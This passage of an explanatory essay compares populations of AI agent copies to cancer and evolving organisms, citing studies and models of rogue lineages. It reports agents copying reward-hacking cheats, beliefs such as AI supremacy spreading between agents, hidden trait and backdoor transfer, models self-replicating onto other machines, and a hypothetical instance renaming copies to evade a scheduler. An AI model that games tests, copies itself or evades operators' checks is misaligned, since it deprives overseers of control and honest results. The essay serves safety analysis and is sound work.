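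Hendrycks acknowledges that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on. A unified system already has some internal coordination, but that may not protect a small system from outside competition. Bostrom argues that a local power could control evolution within its borders, but that rivals would outcompete it if its rules made it less productive. For example, a company that strictly limits its 10,000 copies could lose business to one that doesn't. A singleton, a single power with no rivals, could impose stricter limits without that risk.

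### How an altered note could spread

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of one coding model. Each works for a day, writes a handover note and starts a successor, which reads the note. One instance finds that a machine failure has destroyed its predecessor's work. In its own note, it recommends starting two successors for long jobs in case one fails. Its successors follow the advice and pass it on.

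About one job in five is long, so instances with the line start an average of 1.2 successors, while the others start one. The company pays for only 1,000 machines, and a scheduling program cancels surplus instances at random. The ratio of instances with the line to those without it therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 a day. It starts at 1 to 999, so after *t* days it is

(1 ÷ 999) × 1.2^*t*.

The line reaches half the population on day 38. If handovers took place every hour, it would get there in less than two days. Once every instance belongs to the line, the instances start 1,200 successors a day for 1,000 machines. The scheduler then cancels the only successor of about 14% of jobs each day, while duplicates of other jobs keep running. Starting extra successors was meant to prevent lost work but now causes it, even though the weights are unchanged and no instance has rebelled.

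The result depends heavily on how reliably the line passes on. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for changes in any heritable trait, and Hendrycks uses it to argue that selection need not involve genes. For the share of instances with the line, it is

change in share = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *W* + E(*w* × *d*) ÷ *W*

*z* is 1 for an instance with the line and 0 for one without it, *w* is the number of successors it starts, and *W* is the average of *w*. *d* is the average *z* of an instance's successors minus its own *z*, so it is negative if some of them lose the line. Cov, the covariance, measures whether instances with the line start more successors, and E is the average over all instances. The first term is therefore the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes at the handover.

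If 10% of instances have the line today, the equation gives these shares for tomorrow:

| What happens at the handover | Effect of selection (percentage points) | Effect of handover changes (percentage points) | Share tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All successors keep the line | +1.8 | 0 | 11.8% |
| One in ten successors loses it | +1.8 | −1.2 | 10.6% |
| One in five successors loses it | +1.8 | −2.4 | 9.4% |
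| All keep it, and 5% of the other instances' successors copy it | +1.8 | +4.4 | 16.2% |

The line dies out if more than one successor in six loses it, even though it leads to more copies. If instances read one another's notes, the line can spread mainly by imitation, with selection adding relatively little. The handover term is usually tiny in dividing cells because mutations are rare, but in a population of AI copies it could be larger than the selection term.

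The company could stop the spread by starting every successor without notes, but it would lose the useful lessons too. It could also let only the scheduler decide how many successors to start. The line would still pass from one instance to the next but would no longer lead to extra copies.

### Breeding AIs or letting them go feral

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels developed the evolutionary argument further. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe a breeder scenario, in which humans choose which systems reproduce, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

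Müller and colleagues think that even breeding AI systems could go wrong. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't make them harder to control, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Imperfect control also favors whatever can evade it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria and cancer drugs favor resistant cells. Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to have complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems.

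Boudry and Friederich had already replied to Hendrycks that meeting the three conditions doesn't make a population evolve the way wild animals do. Dogs meet them too, but breeders made many dogs friendly and obedient. AI companies have strong reasons to select helpful systems. Boudry makes the same objection to Müller and colleagues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He notes that people still choose the tests even where a program writes and tests new versions of coding agents. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

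The chess comparison is weak, because a chess program can't start copies of itself or rewrite its instructions. The point about breeding is stronger, at least for weights, since developers usually decide which weights to release. But developers may see only part of what they are selecting. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that people have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, and that behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to.

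The two sides agree more than they appear to. Boudry thinks some AIs will probably reproduce without supervision one day and that attempts to remove them would favor the hardiest. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, but he doesn't expect it to end in catastrophe.

The coding agents fall between the two scenarios. The company seems to act as a breeder when it chooses the model, the tasks and the number of machines. But nobody chose the line about two successors, which spread because the agents could start copies without approval. A unified system can therefore evolve freely in some respects even while people firmly control others.

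### Blind mutation and foreseen change

Mutations in cells don't arise because they would be useful. Suppose a cell line needs three particular changes in a fixed order, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. By the multistage formula, its chance of having all three after 40 years is about one in 100 billion. Cancers still arise because a body has so many cells. An AI agent that knew which three changes it needed could make them all in an afternoon.

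Foresight also lets an agent make changes that only become useful later. Selection can't favor a mutation because it will help in ten years, which is one reason cancers so rarely spread to a second body. An AI could secure outside machines before it needed them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a related idea from Müller and colleagues, that a language model could work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides it. Bacteria gain a similar advantage when they pick up resistance genes from other species instead of waiting for the right mutation.

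Suppose the coding company notices the duplicates and has its scheduler delete any instance whose job name matches another's. If copies changed only by chance, the lineage would survive only where two names happened to differ. But an instance that had read the scheduler's code could give the second copy a new name and advise its successors to do the same. It might sincerely believe this protects the company's work.

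But foresight helps a lineage escape only if an instance has a reason to use it. A cancer cell can spread without any aim, but an agent that plans its escape must already have a goal that conflicts with the system's, or be mistaken about what the system's goal requires. Biology is a poor guide to such plans. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planning directs more of it, and we can't use the slow rise of cancer with age to predict how long a deliberate escape would take.

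Foresight can strengthen defenses in the same way, because operators can run a trial population for a hundred handovers and see which notes spread before any real instance uses them. They can then correct every instance at once. A company could change its scheduler in minutes, whereas the protective variant in the earlier example of selection between bodies took about 3,400 years to reach half the population.

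Instances may also have a reason to guard against changes in their successors. An instance that wants the system's goal to succeed should want its successors to pursue that goal too, and it can check the notes it leaves them. Cells have no comparable safeguard, because DNA repair restores damaged letters regardless of what the genes will do. Hintze leaves open whether a capable model would choose perfect copies or accept some variation for the chance to adapt.

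The company might well have approved the line about two successors without foreseeing the problem, because it is good advice for any one instance and causes trouble only when hundreds follow it. Having another instance review the note would help less than having an independent reviewer, because an instance with the same weights would probably find the same reasoning convincing.

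## What has been seen in groups of AI agents?

No one has reported a rogue lineage arising and taking over in a deployed AI system, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced parts of the process. Agents imitated one another's cheating, models passed on traits through training data, and some models copied themselves to other machines in tests. Researchers have seen the full cycle, in which an inherited difference causes its carriers to be copied more often until they take over, only in artificial populations built to study it.

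### Cheating in teams of agents

The largest of these experiments concern reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. About four fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid preregistered the design, main measure and predictions of every experiment before running it.

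Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code or reported the faulty test, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the wrong answer it expected.

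Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of the team's earlier code, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team file but not the sentence.

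Among the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats that agents could see.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

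Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file (34%) cheated anyway. It's unclear from that figure alone how much seeing the cheat increased cheating, because agents that saw no cheat cheated at rates from 6% to 44%, depending on their instructions.

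Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed the result so much. The teammate's code also shows how to pass a test that every correct solution fails, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats too. If the second explanation is right, agents can still learn the cheat from rejected work that stays visible. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting the rejected work would help.

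Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others always submitted correct code. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The team experiments are better evidence of cause because Vaid controlled what each agent saw in them.

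### Why this resembles infection more than a tumor

In Vaid's experiment, agents with identical weights behaved differently after reading different files, so they differed in a trait. But cheating did not give an agent more successors. The experiment fixed the number of agents, so *w* in Price's equation is the same for all of them and the selection term is zero. Cheating spread only because agents followed an example.

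Cheating spread through Vaid's networks like an infection. A tumor grows because mutant cells produce more mutant cells, while an infection changes individuals that already exist and need not be related. Even a contagious cancer spreads by moving its own cells into a new host. In Vaid's networks, agents passed on only the example of cheating, and deleting the first cheater would not have removed the cheats its neighbors had since written.

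A lineage of AI copies would have to pass its habits to new instances, and the evidence that cheating is inherited this way is weak. Within a single conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had first seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%, so the habit mostly did not carry over. In the 256-agent networks, none of the 3,055 agents who went on to a second problem cheated on it.

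Ideas can survive the step if they include instructions to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted beliefs in one agent and measured whether others adopted and spread them. Some beliefs were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. To find versions that spread well, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted instructions and kept the most successful ones.

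In one setup, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their working memory, so a belief could last only in their files. Some beliefs survived ten handovers, but their wording often changed. For example, a message about AI rights no longer mentioned rights, only a vague "chain of minds". The most stable versions included an instruction to copy the text word for word, which made inheritance more accurate.

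If a carrier of such an idea meets *c* new agents and convinces each with probability *p*, it creates *c* × *p* new carriers on average. The idea spreads if that number is above 1. For example, if one meeting in six succeeds, each carrier must meet more than six new agents for the idea to spread.

These ideas arguably met all three conditions for selection. They varied, later agents inherited them, and versions that failed to convince the next agent died out. But only the text multiplied, and the researchers controlled the number of agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, three of the six models they compared completely resisted the belief in AI supremacy, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

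### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also pass on a trait through text that doesn't mention the trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on those numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes came to share the teacher's preference, although the numbers didn't refer to the animal. Cloud's team called this subliminal learning.

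The original experiments found the effect only when teacher and student started as the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested that limit on small models with public training histories. They counted the students that were more likely than every comparison student to name the teacher's animal, and measured the gain in probability among those students.

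| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore seems possible but usually faint. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' result because their search across many combinations of training settings would reveal effects too small or rare to show up in a few runs.

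Part of the explanation is that when a model learns to prefer an animal, it also chooses some numbers slightly more often. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. Students in one family of models still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, but those in another acquired only 5 to 36%, so frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they retrained every weight. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to learned abilities and, in part, to backdoors, though the students always fell short of their teachers. Backdoors are hidden rules that change a model's behavior when a trigger appears.

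The first row of the table, where transfer is strongest, is the one that applies to copies of one AI. If an operator trained new versions on text from older ones, the new versions could inherit a trait that did not appear in anything a reviewer read. However, the researchers introduced the initial differences themselves, and a teacher's trait had no effect on how many students the teacher had. Without such an effect, a trait that weakens each time it is passed on would tend to fade.

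### Can a model copy itself?

Some models can copy themselves under test conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for self-copying as "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed had conflicting results. But it covered only systems available by mid-2025.

More recent results are clearer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested four models whose weights anyone can download. In runs where the model didn't refuse, the four models set up a working copy of themselves on another test machine 0%, 13%, 19% and 33% of the time. Copies also made further copies, over a chain of three machines. For one model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

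Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no access to their own weights, so they installed another model's weights instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, succeeded in 6% and 0% of runs, respectively. Newer models may do better.

The researchers had instructed the models to do this, so the results measure ability, not inclination. They show reproduction with very accurate inheritance, but no inherited difference that made some copies multiply faster than others. They also don't show that such a population would grow. With a 6% success rate, a copy would need to make about 17 attempts before being shut down to leave an average of one successor.

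### Why cooperation could create a threshold

Growth depends on whether a population gains members faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this for a population of *N* agents that tries to obtain computers and start more agents without permission. Their growth equation is

τ × d*N*/d*t* = *N* × (κ*p* − μ)

Here τ is the time one attempt takes and *p* is the chance that it succeeds. κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the fraction of agents lost during an attempt, for example because someone shuts them down. The population grows when *p* is greater than μ/κ.

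If agents act separately, *p* is the same for each of them however many there are. A large population then grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate as a small one. If they work together, *p* can rise with *N*. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N* ÷ *N*₀)^−β

where *p*₀ is the success rate measured in a test with *N*₀ agents and β measures how much extra agents help. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035 and growth requires a success rate of 20%. The last column below adds invented values for the other two quantities, κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1.

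| Agents | Chance of success | Change in population per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

A group of 16 agents would die out in a test, but more than 463 of the same agents working together would multiply. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that safety tests on small groups can't show that large ones are safe, and recommend increasing the number of agents gradually while measuring how their abilities change.

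Very little of the model is based on measurements. OpenAI has published success rates for one, four and 16 agents on a software-security test and a web-search test, but neither test involves starting more agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to these results but warn against extending it to larger groups, because many other curves would fit three points. For the security test, the fitted β ranges from 0.025 to 0.069, which would put the threshold in the example between about 1,780 agents and about 90.

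The basic model assumes the rest: that computers never run out, that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, and that useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents. Changing the last assumption can completely change the outcome. In a version where agents in large groups hinder one another, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 agents grow.

The model also leaves out evolution. It holds the mix of agents fixed, so no variant can increase its share. Its threshold is a reason to worry about large groups even if every copy is identical, whereas a cancer starts from a single altered cell. In the example, the lineage of one escaped agent would probably die out.

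### Bacteria and insurgents

The economist Sylvain Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, compares AI agents to colonies of bacteria. Bacteria inherit genes from their parents but also exchange small rings of DNA called plasmids, sometimes between species, so a gene for antibiotic resistance can reach bacteria that don't descend from the one in which it arose. Agents can similarly share a trick through text, code or files, whereas cancer cells seldom exchange traits.

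Chassang also compares weak safeguards to antibiotic doses too low to kill susceptible bacteria. Such doses favor resistant bacteria, and an agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards may likewise learn to get around them, then spread what it has learned. Cancer drugs also select for resistant cells, so the bacterial comparison differs from the cancer one mainly in that bacteria share traits.

Chassang adds a comparison with insurgents, small groups that hide in a much larger population and think ahead, because bacteria don't plan. An agent, unlike a tumor cell, could anticipate an inspection. Insurgents also depend on civilians not reporting them, so Chassang proposes training ordinary agents to recognize misbehavior in others and report it clearly.

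Vaid provides some evidence that warnings from other agents can reduce cheating. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, the number of cheats fell from 54 to 18 among 84 agents. But when the shared file had already labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Warnings may help only if they come before the system rewards the behavior.

Cancer begins with cells that share an origin and normally cooperate, and it needs no intention. Neither of the other comparisons captures all of this, because bacteria don't begin as parts of the body they infect, and insurgents start with a goal of their own.

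### The full cycle, so far only in artificial populations

In an experiment by Hintze, all three conditions held and a variant took over. A population of 100 tiny language models, each trained by a program that its parent had output, competed for a fixed amount of computing. At the start, 5.5% of a model's offspring were exact copies. Two mutations made copying more accurate, and after 16 generations 92% were exact copies. All 88 models that could still reproduce had inherited both mutations.

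An earlier run came closer to cancer, because a mutant spread through the population and wiped it out. Hintze had chosen parents by how quickly they reproduced, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce. By generation 17, mutations had destroyed the settings for one model's own training, so it trained very briefly and counted as fast. It filled 99 of the 100 parent places, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

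Chassang ran a simulation in which a full-sized model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, managed 100 imaginary farms. Each farm had a short list of written principles, one of which was to give at least half of its output to humans. Farms that kept more could expand faster. Every round, 40 farms closed, and new ones inherited the principles of the farms that had acquired them. The model also revised each farm's list every round. Over 100 rounds, humans received an average of 14% of the output. When farms also refused to trade with partners that lacked similar rules, humans received 27%. In the best version, farms enforced their rules strictly only while sharing was common, and humans received 33%.

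The farms' principles varied, new farms inherited them, and selfish farms left more successors. But selection may not explain the whole decline, because the revisions also tended to replace promises to humans with advice about seeds and growth. Chassang set the rules that put generous farms at a disadvantage, and Hintze set the rules for reproduction. These experiments show that language models can evolve when someone builds a system that lets them, but not how often this happens in ordinary systems.

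The evidence from deployed AI falls well short of showing the full cycle. In one 2026 incident, agents evaded their developer's limits, and ideas and goals spread between them, but Chassang notes that the official reports don't suggest they made full copies of themselves. To establish that a rogue lineage had taken over, investigators would need records of which instances started which others. They would also have to show that instances with some inherited difference had left more successors, and that the difference had not simply spread by imitation. None of these studies traced lineages in deployed systems, so a small or short-lived case could have gone unnoticed.

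## What does Peto's paradox imply for one vast, long-lived AI system?

Peto's paradox suggests that a system can grow very large and last a long time without rogue lineages taking it over, but only if each of its parts is far safer than the parts of a small system. Whales meet that condition because ancestors with weaker defenses left fewer young. A single AI system with no rivals would not have gone through this kind of selection, so its designers would have to develop equally strong defenses through foresight and testing. Writers disagree about whether the lack of rivals would make the system safer or more fragile.

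### How safe each copy would have to be

Nobody has measured how often AI copies found rogue lineages, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose each copy has a chance *u* per year of founding a lineage that escapes every check, regardless of what happens to the other copies. The chance of at least one escape among *N* copies in *T* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *u*)^(*N* × *T*)

This is the formula for cancer in a body, with years of running copies ("copy-years") in place of cells. A million copies running for ten years make 10 million copy-years, so the total risk stays under 1% only if *u* is about one in a billion or less. A billion copies running for 1,000 years make a trillion copy-years, and *u* would have to be about one in 100 trillion for the same limit. If *u* stayed at one in a billion, the larger system would average 1,000 escapes.

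A barrier is anything a lineage has to get past, such as a review or a limit on new copies. Adding one that independently stops all but one in 1,000 of the lineages that would otherwise escape divides *u* by 1,000.

| System | Risk if *u* is one in a billion | Risk with one more barrier | Risk with two more barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million copies, 10 years | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 1 million copies, 1,000 years | 63% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
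| 1 billion copies, 10 years | over 99.99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 billion copies, 1,000 years | practically 100% | 63% | 0.1% |

The largest system has 100,000 times as many copy-years as the smallest, but two more barriers make it safer than the smallest system without them. Each thousandfold increase in copy-years requires only one more barrier of this quality. Nunney's argument about large animals relies on the same arithmetic, which is good news for anyone who wants to build a large system, provided the barriers are independent.

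In the table, ten times the lifespan adds as much risk as ten times the copies. In a body, ten times the lifespan adds much more risk than ten times the cells, because mutations build up along each line of cells. The same could happen among AI copies if a lineage needed several changes to escape and successors inherited each one. Suppose escape takes three changes in a fixed order, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, and the system maintains a billion lines of copies. By the multistage formula, the system would average 0.00017 escapes in ten years and about 170 in 1,000 years, so a hundredfold longer life would bring a millionfold increase in escapes.

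AI systems have a way around this that bodies lack. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that operators may be able to reset an AI to an earlier state if its goals have drifted. If every line in the example restarted from a clean saved state once a year, no line could build up changes for more than a year, and the average for 1,000 years would fall back to 0.00017. The system's age would then matter less than the time since its last clean restart. But the restart would also have to clear the notes that instances leave for one another, and it could not remove a fault already in the saved state.

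### Flaws that every copy shares

The calculation assumes that barriers fail independently of one another and that copies do too. Identical weights undermine both assumptions.

Suppose two reviewers each miss one dangerous note in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, one dangerous note in a million gets past both. If the reviewers are copies of one model, some of the notes that fool one will also fool the other. Even if the second reviewer misses only a tenth of the notes the first one misses, about one dangerous note in 10,000 gets past both, 100 times as many. Adding a third and a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help. Cells have a similar weakness in p53, since losing that one protein weakens several defenses at once.

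Copies of a model can also fail together because they all have the model's flaws from the start, whereas most mutations arise in one cell at a time. The nearest equivalent in a body is an inherited mutation, such as the faulty RB1 gene that some children carry in every cell. Copies can also respond very similarly to the same input, as the GPT-5.6 Luna agents did in Vaid's cheating experiments.

A shared flaw can make failure rarer but far larger. If a million copies each have a one in a million chance of going rogue in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one goes rogue is 63%, but the chance that more than ten do is only about one in 100 million. If the whole risk instead comes from a single flaw that some rare event would trigger in every copy at once, the chance of any failure that year is one in a million, but a failure would involve all million copies.

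Each copy is equally safe whether the copies fail independently or share a flaw, but an operator would learn about the danger in advance only if they fail independently. Those failures arrive a few at a time, so people can study them and repair the system. With a shared flaw, risk also no longer depends on size in the way Peto's paradox assumes, because the flaw is either in the design or not, and extra copies add to the risk mainly by meeting more situations that might trigger it.

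### Is a growing AI system like a taller person or a whale?

For failures that do arise in individual copies, the effect of size depends on how the system grows. If an operator runs more copies of the same model under the same rules, the system is like a taller person, who has more cells but the same defenses against cancer. The risk of failure should then rise roughly in proportion to the number of copies, as cancer risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of cells in taller women.

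Differences in human size are small compared with how much an AI system could grow. The tallest women in the British study had perhaps one and a half times as many cells as the shortest. A company could go from ten thousand copies of an AI to ten million as fast as it could find the machines. No animal grows to a thousand times the size for which its defenses evolved. Giant dog breeds are a closer match because breeders enlarged them quickly, but even they are only several times heavier than small breeds.

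Redesigning a system for greater size is more like the evolution of whales. New weights, new limits on who may start copies and new ways of monitoring them could make each copy thousands of times safer. But a redesign doesn't automatically improve safety. Whale ancestors grew over millions of years, and at every stage the animals whose cancer defenses lagged behind their size tended to leave fewer young. Designers, by contrast, could double a system's capacity ten times without changing its defenses, and nothing would go wrong for a while.

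A real system would probably alternate between the two kinds of growth, adding copies for long periods and occasionally being redesigned. Its total size would then be a poor guide to its risk, and a better one would be how far it had outgrown the size its barriers were built for. Steady growth is dangerous even if every rogue lineage is too weak to sustain itself. Cadotte proves that such lineages can still accumulate if the authorized population that produces them keeps growing.

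Whales are also a biased sample of large bodies. Any lineage that grew large without better defenses would have died out or shrunk again, so biologists find mostly the successes. Bostrom makes a similar point about evolution in general. Even if life died out before producing observers on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, all observers would still live on a planet where it had survived, so their own history would tell them little about the odds. Whales likewise show that a very large body can keep cancer rare, but not how often an attempt to build one succeeds.

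### Bostrom's case for a system without rivals

Large animals acquired their defenses against cancer through selection between bodies. A singleton would be the only body of its kind, and Bostrom counts this as an advantage.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines an economy of brain emulations that can copy themselves freely. Some of them enjoy music, friendship and conversation. Others work without pause, or hand over most of their thinking to specialized modules that do it more cheaply. The second group earns more and can afford more copies, so its members eventually own nearly everything. The result might be a rich and complicated world in which nobody enjoys anything, or in which nobody is even conscious. Bostrom argues only that we have no good reason to rule this out.

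A government that taxed the relentless workers and subsidized the others would fall behind more productive rivals, just as the company that strictly limits its copies would. Bostrom writes that selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level." A singleton has no rivals, so it could care about something besides output without falling behind.

Bostrom thinks a singleton needs more than a lack of rivals. It would also have to regulate its internal affairs so that nothing inside it could overturn its basic rules, perhaps by banning outright the creation of the most dangerous kinds of agent. It could allow experiments in general, because it could step in later if one turned out badly. That is reassuring for slow changes that everyone can see, but less so for a lineage whose growth compounds. In the example of 10,000 cells, the faster type went from 6% of the tissue to a majority in 30 generations.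 If each generation of AI copies lasted an hour, 30 generations would take little more than a day.

The blogger Scott Alexander brought cancer into the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which collects cases in which competition leaves everyone worse off. In each case, some competitors gain an advantage by giving up something valuable, and the rest have to do the same or lose. In the end nobody is ahead and the valuable thing is gone. Moloch, a name from an Allen Ginsberg poem, stands for the force that seems to keep such systems going although nobody wants them. In one case, rats on a crowded island give up art because those that spend all their time looking for food raise more young. Arms races are another case, and cancer is the ninth on the list. A cell that puts its resources into copying itself outcompetes its neighbors until the body they all depend on dies.

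Alexander doubts that a society could protect itself through isolation, because outsiders would keep competing with it. His remedy is a singleton, a single superintelligent AI that shares human values and tends the world like a gardener, removing whatever threatens the rest.

### A single body has to lose only once

One reader replied that the cancer example supports the opposite conclusion. Evolution never got rid of cancer, but animals survived because there were many bodies. When cancer killed one animal, others lived on with nearly the same genes. A single giant organism might resist cancer much better than any ordinary animal, since it could have an excellent immune system and would use no resources fighting rivals. But it would have to stop every cancer, because after one failure there would be no other body to carry on and nothing to compete with the cancer that killed it.

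A single system with a 0.01% chance of failing in any year has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Now suppose there are 1,000 separate systems, each a hundred times more likely to fail, at 1% a year. About ten fail in a typical year, and the survivors start replacements. The chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 0.01^1000, which is effectively zero.

This example depends at least as much as the earlier one on failures being independent. If all 1,000 systems ran on the same weights and had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of failing together through a shared flaw, the group would be no more secure than the single system. Failures could also spread, as the devils' facial tumors do, if a rogue lineage took over one AI system and used it to attack others. Having many systems therefore protects the group only if they differ in design and are hard to reach from one another. Even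 if the group does well, the failure of one system may be terrible for the people who depend on it.

Bostrom and his critic are describing different effects of selection between groups, which favors whatever helps a group outlast and outgrow the others. Among animals, this includes restraining the body's cells, because bodies that do so leave more young. In Bostrom's economy, selection works against music and friendship because they take time away from work.

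Competition would thus improve an AI system's defenses only if those defenses were profitable. A company whose agents waste half its machines on needless copies will lose business to one that prevents this, so competition would favor a rule against such copying. But competition would do nothing to stop a lineage that earned money for the company while harming everyone else. It would also discourage a costly defense that was unlikely to be needed for centuries, much as selection between bodies does little about cancers that appear after the breeding years. A singleton could adopt defenses against all three problems, but it could not learn from rivals which ones it lacked.

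Assadi's analysis suggests that there are alternatives to both a single ruler and unrestrained competition. He describes three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future. A world government might ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers might coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defense might become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore what its rivals did. With strong coordination or strong defense, several AI systems could coexist, each a backup in case another failed, and none would have to sacrifice everything else to growth.

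Assadi doesn't claim that any of these conditions is likely. He adds that even a planet with a single government might face the problem again if it met a rival civilization from another planet, a point he credits to Lukas Finnveden.

### Would a single system decay?

The economist Robin Hanson raises another worry about systems without competitors in his essay *Will World Government Rot?* He writes that biospheres and industries with many different firms tend to improve over time, while organisms, large software systems, legal codes and empires tend to decay. Innovation also slows in industries that a few firms dominate. The systems that improve consist of many competing parts, any of which can fail without ending the whole.

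Software can decay without mutation or rebellion. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines and customers. Each change makes its parts depend on one another in more ways, so the next change is harder. Reorganizing the program helps for a time, but owners of large systems nearly always end up rewriting them from scratch. Legal codes follow a similar course. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified, and his version later became the basis of much European law.

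Hanson asks whether global governance is more like the industries or the empires, but doesn't answer. He suggests that keeping its parts simple and separate might help, but isn't sure it would be enough. His evidence is also mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, for example, but they don't seem to die at a higher rate than young ones. A 2023 survival analysis of premodern states, which he added to the essay later, supports decay more directly, since it found that states became more vulnerable as they aged.

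This kind of decay could make rogue lineages more likely by weakening the barriers against them, though it is not itself a rogue lineage, because nothing inside the system multiplies to the system's detriment. Suppose that *u* doubled every century because nobody fully understood the aging system. Over 1,000 years, the expected number of escapes would be about 100 times what it would have been with a constant *u*. A lifespan that the designers thought they had allowed for would then be far too long.

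Bostrom's singleton could in principle replace its software one part at a time, as companies do. But a company can buy a replacement that other customers have already tried, while a singleton would have to write its own and depend on it from the first day. In a direct reply to Alexander, Hanson goes further than in the essay on rot. He argues that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only reliable remedy for decay, and that the danger of entrusting everything to one AI outweighs the harm that competition does.

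### Can trials replace selection between bodies?

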